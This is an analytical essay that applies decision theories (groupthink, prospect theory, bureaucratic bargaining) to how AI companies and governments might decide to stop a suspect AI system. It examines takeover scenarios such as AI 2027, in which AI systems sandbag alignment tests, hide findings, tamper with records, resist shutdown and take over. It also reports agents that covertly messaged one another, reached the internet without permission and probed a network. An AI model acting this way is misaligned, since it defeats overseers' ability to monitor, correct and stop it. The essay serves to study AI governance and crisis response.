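Janis built the theory of groupthink from decisions that had gone badly, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam, and contrasted them with two that he thought had gone well, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. Esser (1998) reviewed later tests of the theory in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*. The most thorough study of historical cases, by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, compared ten decisions with an ideal description of groupthink and with descriptions of other good and bad ways of deciding. They agreed with Janis about all seven of his original cases but differed on the causes. They found that faults in structure and procedure mattered, such as a leader who promotes one option or the lack of an orderly way to compare several, but found no support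 for the closeness of the group or the stress of the situation as causes.

Laboratory experiments gave similar results. Researchers made some groups closer than others, for example by putting friends together or offering a prize to the best group. A pooled analysis of nine such studies found no overall link between closeness and the quality of decisions, and in several experiments members of closer groups censored themselves less. The leader's behaviour had more consistent effects. In one experiment, groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used less of the available information. In another, groups tended to adopt their directive leader's preferred solution, although members privately agreed with it less.

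Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) called the evidence for groupthink "at best, mixed". In their own experiments, they told some groups that a video of a poor performance would be shown to training classes. Close-knit groups under this threat made poor decisions, but they did better if they had a ready excuse for failure.

The groupthink label is also easy to apply after a fiasco. Clark McCauley, who re-examined Janis's cases in 1989, thought that during the missile crisis ExCom showed groupthink when it quickly agreed on a military response, but careful judgement when it chose the blockade. If the same people can do both within a week, an analyst can't predict groupthink from the type of group.

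The findings on leadership are firm enough to predict that if the chief executive opens Wednesday's meeting by saying the transcripts look like a false alarm, the committee will discuss fewer facts and options than if she had spoken last. This would be true even if everyone shared her goals and she would have accepted a shutdown. An anonymous poll before the meeting would also show more support for stopping than members express during it.

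### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979. They argued that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually their present situation, and that a loss feels worse than an equal gain feels good. People also tend to prefer a certain gain to a gamble with the same average result, but prefer the gamble when both options are losses. The main exceptions involve very small probabilities.

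In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, from 1981, participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most participants (72%) chose the certain programme. A second group read the same choice described in deaths, with either 400 people certain to die or a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. In that group, 78% chose the gamble.

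An AI company can describe a pause in either way. Suppose that it leads its rival by 60 days and that a pause would cost 30 of them. If it continues and the alarm is false, it keeps all 60. If the alarm is real, it later has to shut the system down and loses all 60. With even odds, both options leave it 30 days ahead on average. (This example leaves out the harm that the system itself might do.)

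One memo to the executives says that a pause means losing half the lead, which sets the reference point at today's 60 days. Another says that a pause would secure a month's lead, which sets it at zero. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a gain of x feels worth x^0.88 and a loss of x feels worth −2.25·x^0.88. Applied to the two memos, their formula gives these values:

| Wording of the memo | Pause | Continue |
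|---|---|---|
| "Losing half our lead" | −44.9 | −41.3 |
| "Securing a month's lead" | 19.9 | 18.4 |

The executives continue after reading the first memo and pause after reading the second. The differences in the table are small, but they grow when the calculation also includes the theory's claim that people give too little weight to middling and high probabilities. With the 1992 estimates of this effect added, executives who read the first memo would pause only if the chance of a real alarm exceeded about 64%, while those who read the second would pause if it exceeded about 29%. A company that maximised its average lead would switch at 50%, whichever memo it had read.

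The theory is hard to apply outside the laboratory because nobody can observe a reference point. The executives might measure gains and losses from their current lead, from the lead they had promised investors, or from the rival's position. An analyst who already knows the decision can pick whichever reference point fits it. Analysts can guard against this by setting the reference point from documents written before the crisis.

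Suppose two companies each lead by 60 days, but one led by 120 days until last month. If its executives still think of 120 days as normal, the theory predicts that they will feel they are already losing and accept more risk to recover. Model I's stopping calculation would produce the same result for both companies.

### Do groups correct their members' biases?

One executive's fear of loss need not decide the matter, because colleagues might notice it and object. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer and colleagues tested this possibility in three large group experiments, published as *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022). They chose three biases that other researchers had linked to aggressive foreign policy:

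- reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it
- intentionality bias, which means assuming that a harmful act was deliberate
- the taste for risk when facing losses, as in the disease experiment

The experiments compared individuals with horizontal groups, whose members decided as equals, and with hierarchical groups, which had a leader. Groups were just as biased as individuals, and neither structure reduced the bias significantly. Diverse groups were about as biased as more uniform ones but slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

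In an AI race that is a trust dilemma, reactive devaluation could lead executives to dismiss a rival's credible offer to stop simply because it came from the rival. Intentionality bias could instead lead a committee to see deliberate deception in an innocent transcript and stop the system over a false alarm. The same bias that makes a government aggressive may therefore make an AI company cautious.

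In a newer experiment, reported in *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues asked people to judge an adversary's resolve, either alone or in groups. The groups began with higher estimates than individuals did and revised them less when given new information. If committees treat evidence about AI the same way, one that judged the first transcripts harmless would respond less to Monday's batch than its members would have separately. An analyst could easily mistake that weaker response for the result of a bargain or a hidden goal.

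The usual objection to these experiments, that leaders think differently from ordinary participants, is weaker than it seems. Kertzer compared 162 experimental treatments tested on both political elites and the public, and concluded in 2022 that political scientists overstate how much the two groups differ. The experiments still do not show how AI executives behave.

### Options that leaders never compare

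Alex Mintz's poliheuristic theory, as set out in *Applied Decision Analysis* (2005), divides a decision into two stages. The leader first discards any option that would do her serious political harm, then weighs the advantages and disadvantages of those that remain. Mintz calls the first stage "non-compensatory" because an option's other merits cannot make up for the political damage.

Mintz suggests rating each option from −10 (very bad) to +10 (very good) on every consideration that matters. With invented ratings, the chief executive's choice might look like this:

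| | Continue | Restrict | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −8 | 3 | 9 |
| Research and sales | 5 | 1 | −2 |
| Relations with the government | −3 | 1 | 6 |
| Her own position | 3 | −1 | −8 |
| Total | −3 | 4 | 5 |

If she compared the options' total scores, she would stop the system. But she first discards any option that scores below −5 on her own position, and stopping the system does, because she expects the investors to demand her dismissal for it. She therefore rules out the safest option before comparing totals, and chooses the restriction.

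Suppose Monday's transcripts show that the restriction hardly works, and its safety rating falls from 3 to −2. Stopping then has the higher total, 5 to −1, but she has already discarded it. If her largest investors promised to support her, raising the political rating of stopping from −8 to −3, that option would return to the list and win with a total of 10. The theory therefore predicts that stronger evidence about the system may not change a decision that political protection would change. It also predicts sudden shifts in policy. A public scandal could make both continuing and restricting politically unacceptable, and the company would go straight to a full stop without learning anything new about its system.

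In the committee of ten, someone had to keep an option off the agenda. Here the leader removes it herself, possibly before the meeting.

Mintz counted more than 40 articles and chapters that had used the theory, on leaders from Eisenhower to Saddam Hussein, and considered the support strong. For example, he and David Brulé found that presidents tended to act in a crisis when the American public strongly opposed inaction. Mintz also named findings that would refute the theory, including that leaders let an option's strengths make up for its political weakness from the start, and that the order in which they consider things makes no difference.

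But Mintz and his collaborators did much of this work themselves, and the theory has no threshold, fixed in advance, for how much political damage rules out an option. An analyst who knows that a leader rejected an option can always call the damage unbearable. In the missile crisis, for example, ExCom quickly agreed on a military response and then chose carefully among military options, which fits Mintz's two stages as well as it fits McCauley's claim of groupthink. Yet on 18 October Bundy still suggested that the United States leave the missiles alone, an option that, under Mintz's theory, should already have been ruled out.

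Leaders can also be wrong about what others will refuse to accept. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), by Kertzer and colleagues, draws on surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. A chief executive might similarly rule out a shutdown that her investors would have accepted.

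### Who has the final say?

Mintz's theory centres on one leader and groupthink requires a group, so an analyst choosing between them has to find out who can actually decide. In *Who Makes Foreign Policy Decisions and How* (1989), Margaret and Charles Hermann called those who can decide the "ultimate decision unit". Its members can commit the government's resources and prevent anyone else in the government from reversing the commitment. The unit may be a predominant leader, a single group, or several independent actors.

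In a coalition of independent actors, no member can commit the state without the others' agreement. Such a coalition is easy to overlook because it may have no office or regular meeting. Stempel and his co-authors argue that these coalitions are common, for instance in multiparty cabinets.

The Hermanns' distinction can serve as a rule for choosing among Allison's models. The table is a reconstruction.

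| Who can commit the company | Most useful model |
|---|---|
| A dominant leader | Model I, with the leader's own goals in place of the company's |
| A single group, loyal to itself | Model I if it weighs the options properly, groupthink if it doesn't |
| A single group whose members speak for departments | Model III, with close attention to the voting rule |
| A coalition of independent actors | Model III, with deadlock likely if each can refuse |

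Model II has no row because routines operate before and after the choice. They determine what any decision unit hears and what staff do with its orders.

Beasley, Kaarbo and colleagues (2001), in *People and Processes in Foreign Policymaking*, applied the framework to 65 cases from 31 countries. For each case, an analyst identified the decision unit and answered the framework's questions about it, which led to one of six outcomes, such as deadlock or a lopsided compromise. That outcome matched the historical record in 54 cases, or 83%.

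This does not measure how well the framework forecasts, because the analysts could look up the outcomes of the events they studied, most of them were graduate students, and the cases were not a representative sample. When the students were highly confident in every judgement the framework required, 95% of cases matched, compared with 47% when they were highly confident in none. An outsider in the first days of an AI crisis is likely to lack high confidence in any of these judgements. The framework also added little when everyone in the unit agreed from the start, as the British cabinet did after the invasion of the Falkland Islands.

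Later theories are more useful when the apparent leader can't decide alone. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in 1979, officials in Washington believed they were dealing with one man, Ayatollah Khomeini. Beasley and colleagues conclude that the hostages' fate depended on a coalition of militant clerics, moderates, students and Khomeini himself, which would explain why Iran's behaviour kept changing. A government that negotiates only with an AI company's chief executive could make the same mistake if her investors or computing supplier can block what she promises.

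The decision unit can also change during a crisis. One executive may be able to stop the suspect system in an hour, but to restart it she may need her board, the computing supplier and a ministry to agree. A pause that one person began could then last for weeks, although nobody wanted that. A forecaster who used a single model for both decisions would miss this.

In earlier work on 25 countries, the Hermanns found that decision-making units that paid little attention to outside pressure took more extreme action than units open to it, which were more cautious and compromised more often. This suggests that a dominant chief executive who ignores outsiders is more likely to choose a full stop or no change at all, and that a committee that needs unanimity and answers to outsiders is more likely to settle on a partial measure.

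### Multiple advocacy

The political scientist Alexander George wanted to improve decisions more than to predict them. In 1972 he proposed "multiple advocacy", a way for a president to use the disagreements that Allison had described. Officials argue for their different views in front of the president, who listens like a judge and then decides. A neutral manager, whom George called the custodian, keeps the debate fair. If nobody is arguing for an unpopular option, the custodian finds someone who will, and if one side lacks information or staff, he supplies them.

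George set three conditions. The advocates must have roughly equal expertise, influence and skill in argument, the president must take part and keep order, and there must be enough time for a real debate. In the company with the transcripts, inviting the heads of product and safety to speak wouldn't be enough to meet the first condition, because the head of safety has the less certain evidence. The custodian would also have to provide the head of safety with engineers, computing time and access to the system's logs. She would need tools other than the suspect system to study the logs, since that system could mislead both sides.

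The method takes up the leader's time, and officials who lose an open argument may leak it or resist the decision. It is also hard to keep the custodian neutral, because in Washington the natural candidate is the national security adviser, who usually has his own views. Redd and Mintz, in *Policy Perspectives on National Security and Foreign Policy Decision Making*, review a theory that disagreement can go too far. In "polythink", the opposite of groupthink, a group's members see the problem so differently that they cannot agree on a coherent plan.

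Most of the evidence for multiple advocacy is indirect. Janis and two colleagues scored American decisions in 19 international crises for faults such as a poor search for information or a failure to consider alternatives. According to Esser, decisions with more faults had worse results for American interests and led to more international conflict. George would expect this, but the hardest crises may cause both hasty decision-making and bad results.

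A larger study, *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024) by Tyler Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, suggests that the balance of a debate does affect what leaders do. It covers 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and uses machine learning to estimate how hawkish each of 1,134 decision-makers was. The more that hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to choose conflict, even after accounting for his own inclinations. A custodian could therefore change a decision by bringing in another advocate, without giving anyone more formal power.

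This can be reconciled with the finding that diverse groups were as biased as uniform ones. Hawks and doves disagree, so changing the balance between them can change the result, but debate will not remove a bias that everyone shares. If every executive thinks the company must not lose its lead, a second advocate will argue from the same assumption. The head of safety might do better to question that reference point than to produce more transcripts.

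Multiple advocacy yields a prediction that Model III does not. Suppose the executives at two companies have the same goals and the same power over one another. At one company, the head of safety gets three engineers and a week to prepare the case for a full stop, while at the other, the head of safety speaks from memory. The first company should consider a full stop more seriously and choose it more often when the evidence supports it. Few companies will have a week to decide whether to stop a suspect system, so the method is likely to matter more in deciding whether to restart it.

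## Which models do AI takeover scenarios use?

Some of the most detailed forecasts of an AI crisis are scenarios, in which researchers describe month by month how a dangerous AI system might emerge and how people would respond. A scenario's writer has to decide who makes each choice, so every scenario relies on some model of decision-making, even if the writer doesn't know Allison's work. Forecasters who rely on a scenario's conclusions also accept its model. For example, a scenario that treats a government as one person can't show how a different adviser might have changed the government's policy.

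### A coding rule

When social scientists sort passages of text into categories by a fixed rule, they call it coding. The rule here applies to single decisions, because a writer may describe a company as a group of quarrelling executives and its government as one person. It consists of four questions:

1. Who acts in the text: people and groups inside an organisation, or simply "China" or "the company"?
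2. Do those who act have conflicting goals?
3. Does a procedure or an existing plan shape the result?
4. Could other people, with the same evidence, have produced a different result?

A decision falls under Model I if a company or country acts as a unit and the writer explains what it does by its aims. It falls under Model II if a procedure or plan largely settles the result, and other people in the same posts would have done much the same. It falls under Model III if people inside one organisation or government want different things and the result depends on who those people are. If one dominant person decides, the decision falls under Model I, with that person's goals in place of the organisation's.

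Quarrels between countries don't count towards Model III, because two governments can threaten each other while each acts as a single player, as in the formal race models. The rule and its results are a reconstruction, and another reader could code some of the decisions differently. It is especially hard to judge whether different decision-makers would have chosen differently, because most writers give only one version of the story.

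### One memo and two votes

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the crucial part of its story twice. By September 2027, AI systems do most of the research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Its newest system, Agent-4, is secretly misaligned and plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of the company. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

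The safety researchers find that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added, which suggests that they had been underperforming on purpose. Probes of the system's internal activity also indicate that it often processes ideas about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, but together they worry the researchers, who circulate a memo. In a series of tense meetings, they ask the company to shelve Agent-4 and go back to the older Agent-3. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is only circumstantial and they fear losing the lead to China.

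A whistleblower then leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The leak adds no evidence about Agent-4, but it changes the action channel. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign allies are furious, and the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The White House worries about job losses and the power of a private company as well as misalignment. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest.

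The researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead, unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or quickly negotiates a treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 would get more safety training and better monitoring, and work would continue at almost full speed.

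In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4, which leads to a takeover in which AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and humans remain in control.

Both votes follow the same memo, leak and hearing. If the same ten people sit on the committee in both endings, two of them vote differently in the second. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment. But the public is already alarmed before the endings diverge. In October, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and the figure is the same in the slowdown ending. The votes must therefore differ because two unnamed members respond differently to the same pressure and evidence.

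If only one member had changed sides, the vote would have been tied at 5–5. Assuming a motion needs a majority, a tie on a motion to slow down would leave Agent-4 running as before, but a tie on a motion to continue using it would end the committee's permission. Whether one member could change the outcome would therefore depend on how the chair worded the motion.

The writers drafted the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them at each step. They added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, so the equal margins don't mean they thought the two results equally likely. A forecaster can infer from the two votes that informed people found both results believable, but not that each has a 50% chance.

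### Two partial measures

The chief executive's plan falls between a full stop and no change, like the restriction that beat both in the earlier ten-person example. That restriction removed a substantial part of the danger, whereas his plan barely slows the work. It still sounds like a middle course, and undecided members may find it easier to accept from someone who seems to have no preference.

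In the race ending, OpenBrain does roughly what he suggested. It announces additional safeguards, but its leaders are too easily convinced that these are enough. The safeguards are quick fixes, such as editing the document that describes how the AI should behave and retraining it a little, and they remove the warning signs without correcting the misalignment.

The safety researchers don't get an immediate shutdown in the slowdown ending either. A strong "accelerationist faction" remains, so OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running but locks the memory that its copies share. The half a million copies now have to message one another in English, which weaker AI systems can read. No one had proposed this at the hearing. It is a resultant in Allison's sense and fits the bargaining model better than the vote does.

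OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its alignment team's expertise about fivefold. The researchers take frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each the same questions about its past research. The versions all claim the work is too complicated to explain, but contradict one another when asked about details. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to interpret the inner workings of AI systems and had hidden the discovery. OpenBrain's leaders then shut Agent-4 down. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that most people would have accepted far less evidence.

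Both the quick fixes and the memory lock are partial measures, but the quick fixes leave the safety researchers with less to show the committee than before, while the memory lock gives them more because the copies can't coordinate their answers. A forecaster who predicted only that the company would choose a partial measure would be right in both endings, but wouldn't know whether the AI would take over.

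### Is the vote really bargaining?

The people at the hearing argue mostly about facts, such as how strong the evidence is and how close the rival has come. Ten people who all wanted to avoid both an AI takeover and a Chinese victory could still disagree about these facts. Thompson and Tuden would expect people who disagree only about facts not to trade concessions for votes, and nobody in the story does.

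The goals also seem to conflict. The chief executive hides his preference, which he would not need to do if everyone wanted the same thing, and the accelerationists keep enough influence after losing the vote to prevent an immediate shutdown. The decision therefore belongs under Model III, although a reader who gave more weight to the hearing than to what followed could call it a disagreement about probabilities.

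AI 2027 makes less use of Model II, but it includes several details relevant to an analysis of routines. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the British government's AI institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company, so British officials learn nothing about the systems it uses internally. The company also already had AI lie detectors, but had ignored them because they raised so many false alarms.

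The vote is hard to reconcile with an August agreement between officials and OpenBrain to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres "where anything suspicious is detected". The October memo reports suspicious behaviour in the company's most powerful AI, yet the committee debates and votes without anyone invoking the system. Perhaps its designers had an escape attempt in mind and the memo went to different people. In a Model II analysis, the central question would be why nobody invoked the system, because a company with a rule like OpenAI's 30-minute pause might have switched Agent-4 off before the first meeting.

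### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China mostly act as units. China's decision to steal an OpenBrain system is close to a textbook Model I calculation. Chinese leaders believe they can probably steal only once, because OpenBrain will then improve its security. They can steal Agent-1 now, or wait for a better system and risk being too late. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. The American president orders cyberattacks in retaliation, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

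Their diplomacy follows the same pattern. In the slowdown ending, diplomats consider doing nothing, going to war, halting AI development, merging the two countries' research or creating an international regulator. Neither country wants to be seen as giving in, and neither trusts the technical means of checking on the other, so they do nothing. Two cautious players in a trust dilemma can fail to cooperate in this way.

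Some passages in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, particularly in the online edition, mention disagreements inside the Chinese and American governments. In 2026, hawks in the Chinese Communist Party persuade the General Secretary to back an AI programme that he had been avoiding. By August 2027, Chinese hawks want action against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of American AI chips, while doves recommend another attempt at theft, perhaps by getting people inside a data centre. In Washington, intelligence agencies worry mainly that an escaped AI might ally itself with a foreign power, a concern one would expect given their role.

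Such passages would support Model III if the factions traded concessions with their leaders, blocked them or changed an order while carrying it out. In China the factions mainly give advice. In 2026 the hawks change the General Secretary's mind, but he still makes the decision, so it counts as Model I with a dominant leader under the coding rule. The August debate between hawks and doves leads to no clear decision. In the race ending, Chinese safety experts frighten the General Secretary with evidence of misalignment, and he changes China's policy, offering large concessions for a treaty to pause.

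The American government is less unified. In February 2027, a staff member gives the President options ranging from no change to full nationalisation of OpenBrain. He defers to his advisers, technology industry leaders who tell him that nationalisation would destroy the source of the country's AI gains. With different advisers, he might well have chosen differently. In the race ending, China offers a treaty, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he should stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

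Explaining another American decision takes both Model II and Model III. In August, officials draw up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to give OpenBrain the computing power of American companies that have fallen behind. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. In the slowdown ending, the President carries out the plan in November. Model II explains why the option is ready when he needs it. Model III explains why he also has to win over the leaders of the other companies, who agree in return for concessions that include a place in the project. The project's new leadership balances several chief executives against government officials.

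The uneven detail probably reflects what the writers knew. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and the AI Futures Project lists experience there among the sources for the scenario. None of the writers had comparable experience of the Chinese leadership. Allison also lacked inside knowledge of Moscow, so neither account shows that American officials bargain over decisions while officials in rival governments just follow orders.

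### A president who decides alone

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from the same premises with two main changes. OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. A whistleblower leaks researchers' memo about Agent-4 to the same newspaper. OpenBrain again locks the shared memory under public pressure, but this time no committee votes on what to do next.

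The President instead orders Agent-4 and a competitor's system, Elara-3, to test each other under Department of Energy supervision. Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. Federal leaders are divided, although the scenario doesn't identify the sides. The White House then decides that it cannot let an AI that is more likely than not misaligned keep running, and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy of Agent-4.

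In the stopping calculation, suppose that stopping would remove the whole danger, that the delay would do no harm, and that China would certainly take the lead. The government should then stop if p is greater than M/L. A threshold of one half fits a government that thinks losing the race to China is half as bad as losing control to an AI. A president who thought the two equally bad would not stop unless losing control was certain. The result could depend on who was president, but the scenario attributes the decision to the White House as a whole, so it falls under Model I.

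The AI Futures Project lists a somewhat more competent American government among its minor assumptions. In its scenario, a more competent government also behaves more like a single person. But a government can have one of these qualities without the other, as George's case for multiple advocacy implies. A united White House could have agreed on the wrong opinion.

Model III doesn't fit an earlier episode, even though the episode involves a dispute among executives. In the spring of 2027, executives debate whether to release their new AI agents. Some want more time to fix faults and would rather use the computing power for research. Others argue that the first company to release will attract more customers and investors, and they win. In the scenario, this happens across the industry because of commercial pressure. If executives at different companies have the same argument and reach the same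 answer, replacing a few of them would probably have changed little.

The most detailed negotiation in the story is among AI systems. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for most of the resources of outer space, and they eventually agree with Elara-3 on a split of 50%, 25% and 25%. Each system behaves like a unitary actor with one set of goals, and most of the story's conflict is between actors of this kind.

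### A chief executive who has already won

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, by Alex Kastner (2025), describes a human takeover but includes the same kind of committee. Kastner assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, but that it is harder to check which goals a system has. He also assumes that one company is well ahead and that its chief executive wants power. Members of the project estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, provided that no AI takes over first.

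In the story, OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside, so he secretly makes the company's AI systems loyal to himself. A few compliant employees give him the access he needs because they believe he is investigating spies. Secrecy has isolated the company's teams from one another, and the company never made security a priority because it might have slowed research. These organisational weaknesses make the plot possible, but they would not have led to a coup under a less ambitious chief executive.

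The President then creates an Oversight Committee, whose members vote on company decisions. The chief executive loses his special access and much of his formal influence. Several members have large egos and consider seizing more power. The committee's meetings look like a good example of Model III, but the votes can't change the outcome, because the AI systems that carry out the decisions already serve one of the members. Krasner's objection that studying the meeting can hide who has the power applies here.

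Kastner also points out that an outsider couldn't distinguish this story from one in which the AI is using the chief executive and later turns on him. Model I would help little, because an analyst would have to infer a single actor's goals without knowing who the actor was.

The table shows how seven decisions from these scenarios are coded. The row label "Competing AIs" refers to the story with several companies, and "Coup" to the one about the chief executive.

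| Decision | Who acts | Do goals conflict? | Does procedure matter? | Other people, other result? | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: whether to slow down | Ten committee members | Partly | Somewhat, through the voting rule | Yes, in the two endings | III |
| *AI 2027*: theft of Agent-2 | China's leaders | No | Little | Not shown | I |
| *AI 2027*: pooling computing power | The President and company leaders | Yes | Yes, through the August plan | Possibly | II and III |
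| *AI 2027*: refusal of a treaty | The President, advised by OpenBrain | Little | Little | Possibly | I, dominant leader |
| Competing AIs: release of new agents | Executives at several companies | Yes | Little | Probably not | I |
| Competing AIs: shutdown of Agent-4 | The White House | Unclear | Yes, through compulsory tests | Not shown | I |
| Coup: secret control of the AI systems | One chief executive | Yes, with the government | Yes, through weak security | Yes | I, dominant leader |

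These decisions are turning points, not a random sample, so the counts can't show how common each model is in scenarios generally. Model II alone never explains a decision, probably because stories about a few large choices leave little room for routines.

### What a tabletop exercise assumes

For its scenario writing, the AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people role-play a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. The exercises provide only limited independent evidence about whether bargaining determines decisions, because although the players choose their own moves, the organisers settle much of the answer when they assign the roles.

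Suppose that in an exercise with six players, one plays the whole of China and three others play OpenBrain's chief executive, its head of safety and a government official. No disagreement can occur inside the Chinese government, however skilled its player is. The other three will probably bargain, because the organisers have given people with different jobs a decision to make together. A writer who based a scenario on this exercise could portray a divided company and a united China without having considered whether either was realistic.

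The players' instructions also affect what an exercise can show. If a role card tells the head of product to protect Thursday's launch, his support for the launch is no evidence that people's jobs determine their positions. The organisers could instead give him only the information his job would give him, such as the cost of a delay, and let him form his own view. That would make the exercise a fairer test, and closer to what Schub found among real advisers.

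Routines are even harder to include. When a player in an afternoon-long game says that she is shutting the system down, the organiser usually has to announce the result at once, and nobody plays the engineer who discovers that the older system no longer works. Unless organisers build in such failures, players will think that reaching a decision is the hard part of a crisis.

### Why scenario writers simplify

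Scenario writers have good reasons to leave out most of what Model III would require. The AI Futures Project complains that claims about the future are often vague. It compares its task to predicting how a third world war would go, which it considers impossible to do well but worth attempting. The American military makes a similar attempt when it runs war games about a conflict over Taiwan. Writing a complete, concrete story raises questions that the writers hadn't considered, and readers can check years later who was right. A story that followed every official's career and alliances would be far longer and no more likely to come true in its details.

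Writers can also learn more by changing only a few things at a time. In the story with several companies, the AI Futures Project kept the dates of *AI 2027* because it thought changing too many variables at once would make the analysis less clear, even though 2027 was not its median forecast for superhuman AI. Similarly, a writer studying how closer competition affects the race can reasonably treat each government as a single actor.

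The older post *Success without dignity* acknowledges this kind of simplification. Its writer says his earlier stories about avoiding catastrophe relied on "a couple of key actors" (a leading AI company and an organisation for standards and monitoring) making many good choices. He argues that such stories are not the only hope, because the world might avoid an AI takeover even without much more work on the problem.

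Other writers use several scenarios so that readers don't rely too heavily on one. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) built the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* by consulting experts and working systematically through the main uncertainties. Their institute, the Centre for Future Generations, describes the scenarios as starting points for planning and wants policymakers to test their plans against all five. This is a sound use of simplified stories, but if all five treated each government as a single actor, the plans would remain untested against a divided government.

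The bargaining model is also hard to apply to fictional companies. Kokotajlo and colleagues invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out any real company, and AI Futures Project adds in the coup story that any resemblance to real people is coincidental. This is fair to real people and probably wise, but it removes most of the information used in Model III, such as who owes whom a favour, who was right last time and who can survive a fight with the board. The two members whose votes determine which ending *AI 2027* reaches have no names, posts or histories, so a reader can't work out what would have persuaded them.

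## What do AI companies' own crisis decisions show?

AI companies publish less detail about their crisis decisions than scenario writers do about imagined ones. They give dates, a list of what they stopped and some reasons, but seldom say who argued for what. Enough is public about four episodes to compare them with Allison's models. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice paused some of its work, Anthropic halted some of its own, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release. The comparisons are reconstructions, and those for 2026 rely mostly on what the companies chose to publish.

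### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The four directors behind the decision were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, held the other two seats, and Brockman resigned the same day. The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any staff who followed them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Late on 21 November, the company announced that Altman would return.

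In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, so four votes were now enough to remove him. The outside directors asked Sutskever to set out his concerns, and he wrote them a 52-page memo that drew heavily on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

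This is the most direct evidence for Model III in any of the four cases, because a participant describes counting votes. If Sutskever had sided with Altman, the board would have split three to three and Altman would presumably have stayed. The settlement also looks like a resultant. Altman got his job back but not, at first, his board seat, and he accepted an investigation. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

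Model I explains the events poorly if the company is the single actor, because OpenAI dismissed and reinstated Altman within five days without learning anything new about his candour. It explains them better if the board is the actor. The directors may have expected the dismissal to cause little disruption, then learned over the weekend that they could lose nearly the whole staff. They could have found this out sooner by asking, but Toner later said they had told almost nobody because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. Model II adds little, though the use of two interim chief executives suggests that nobody had prepared a succession.

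The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal and concluded in March 2024 that it had followed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. Toner said two months later that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The two accounts are compatible, since inaccurate information about safety could itself have broken the board's trust. Sutskever's testimony also needs some caution because he was a party to the dispute, changed sides during it, and testified two years afterwards.

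The episode shows that a board may have the authority to make a decision without the power to make it last. On paper the directors were what the Hermanns call the ultimate decision unit, but by Monday they needed the consent of the staff and Microsoft. A board that ordered the shutdown of a valuable AI system could meet the same resistance if employees thought the alarm was false. If employees shared the board's alarm, their threat to leave would strengthen its position. The episode can't show how directors would weigh ambiguous transcripts, because the board wasn't deciding what to do about a suspect AI system.

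### The decisions before the Hugging Face attack

The pauses of 2026 followed an attack by OpenAI's agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks. OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop them. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents in an internal store of software packages, and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged systematic probing of the internal network. Responders traced the probing to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the on-call staff advised against stopping the test, saying this wasn't required.

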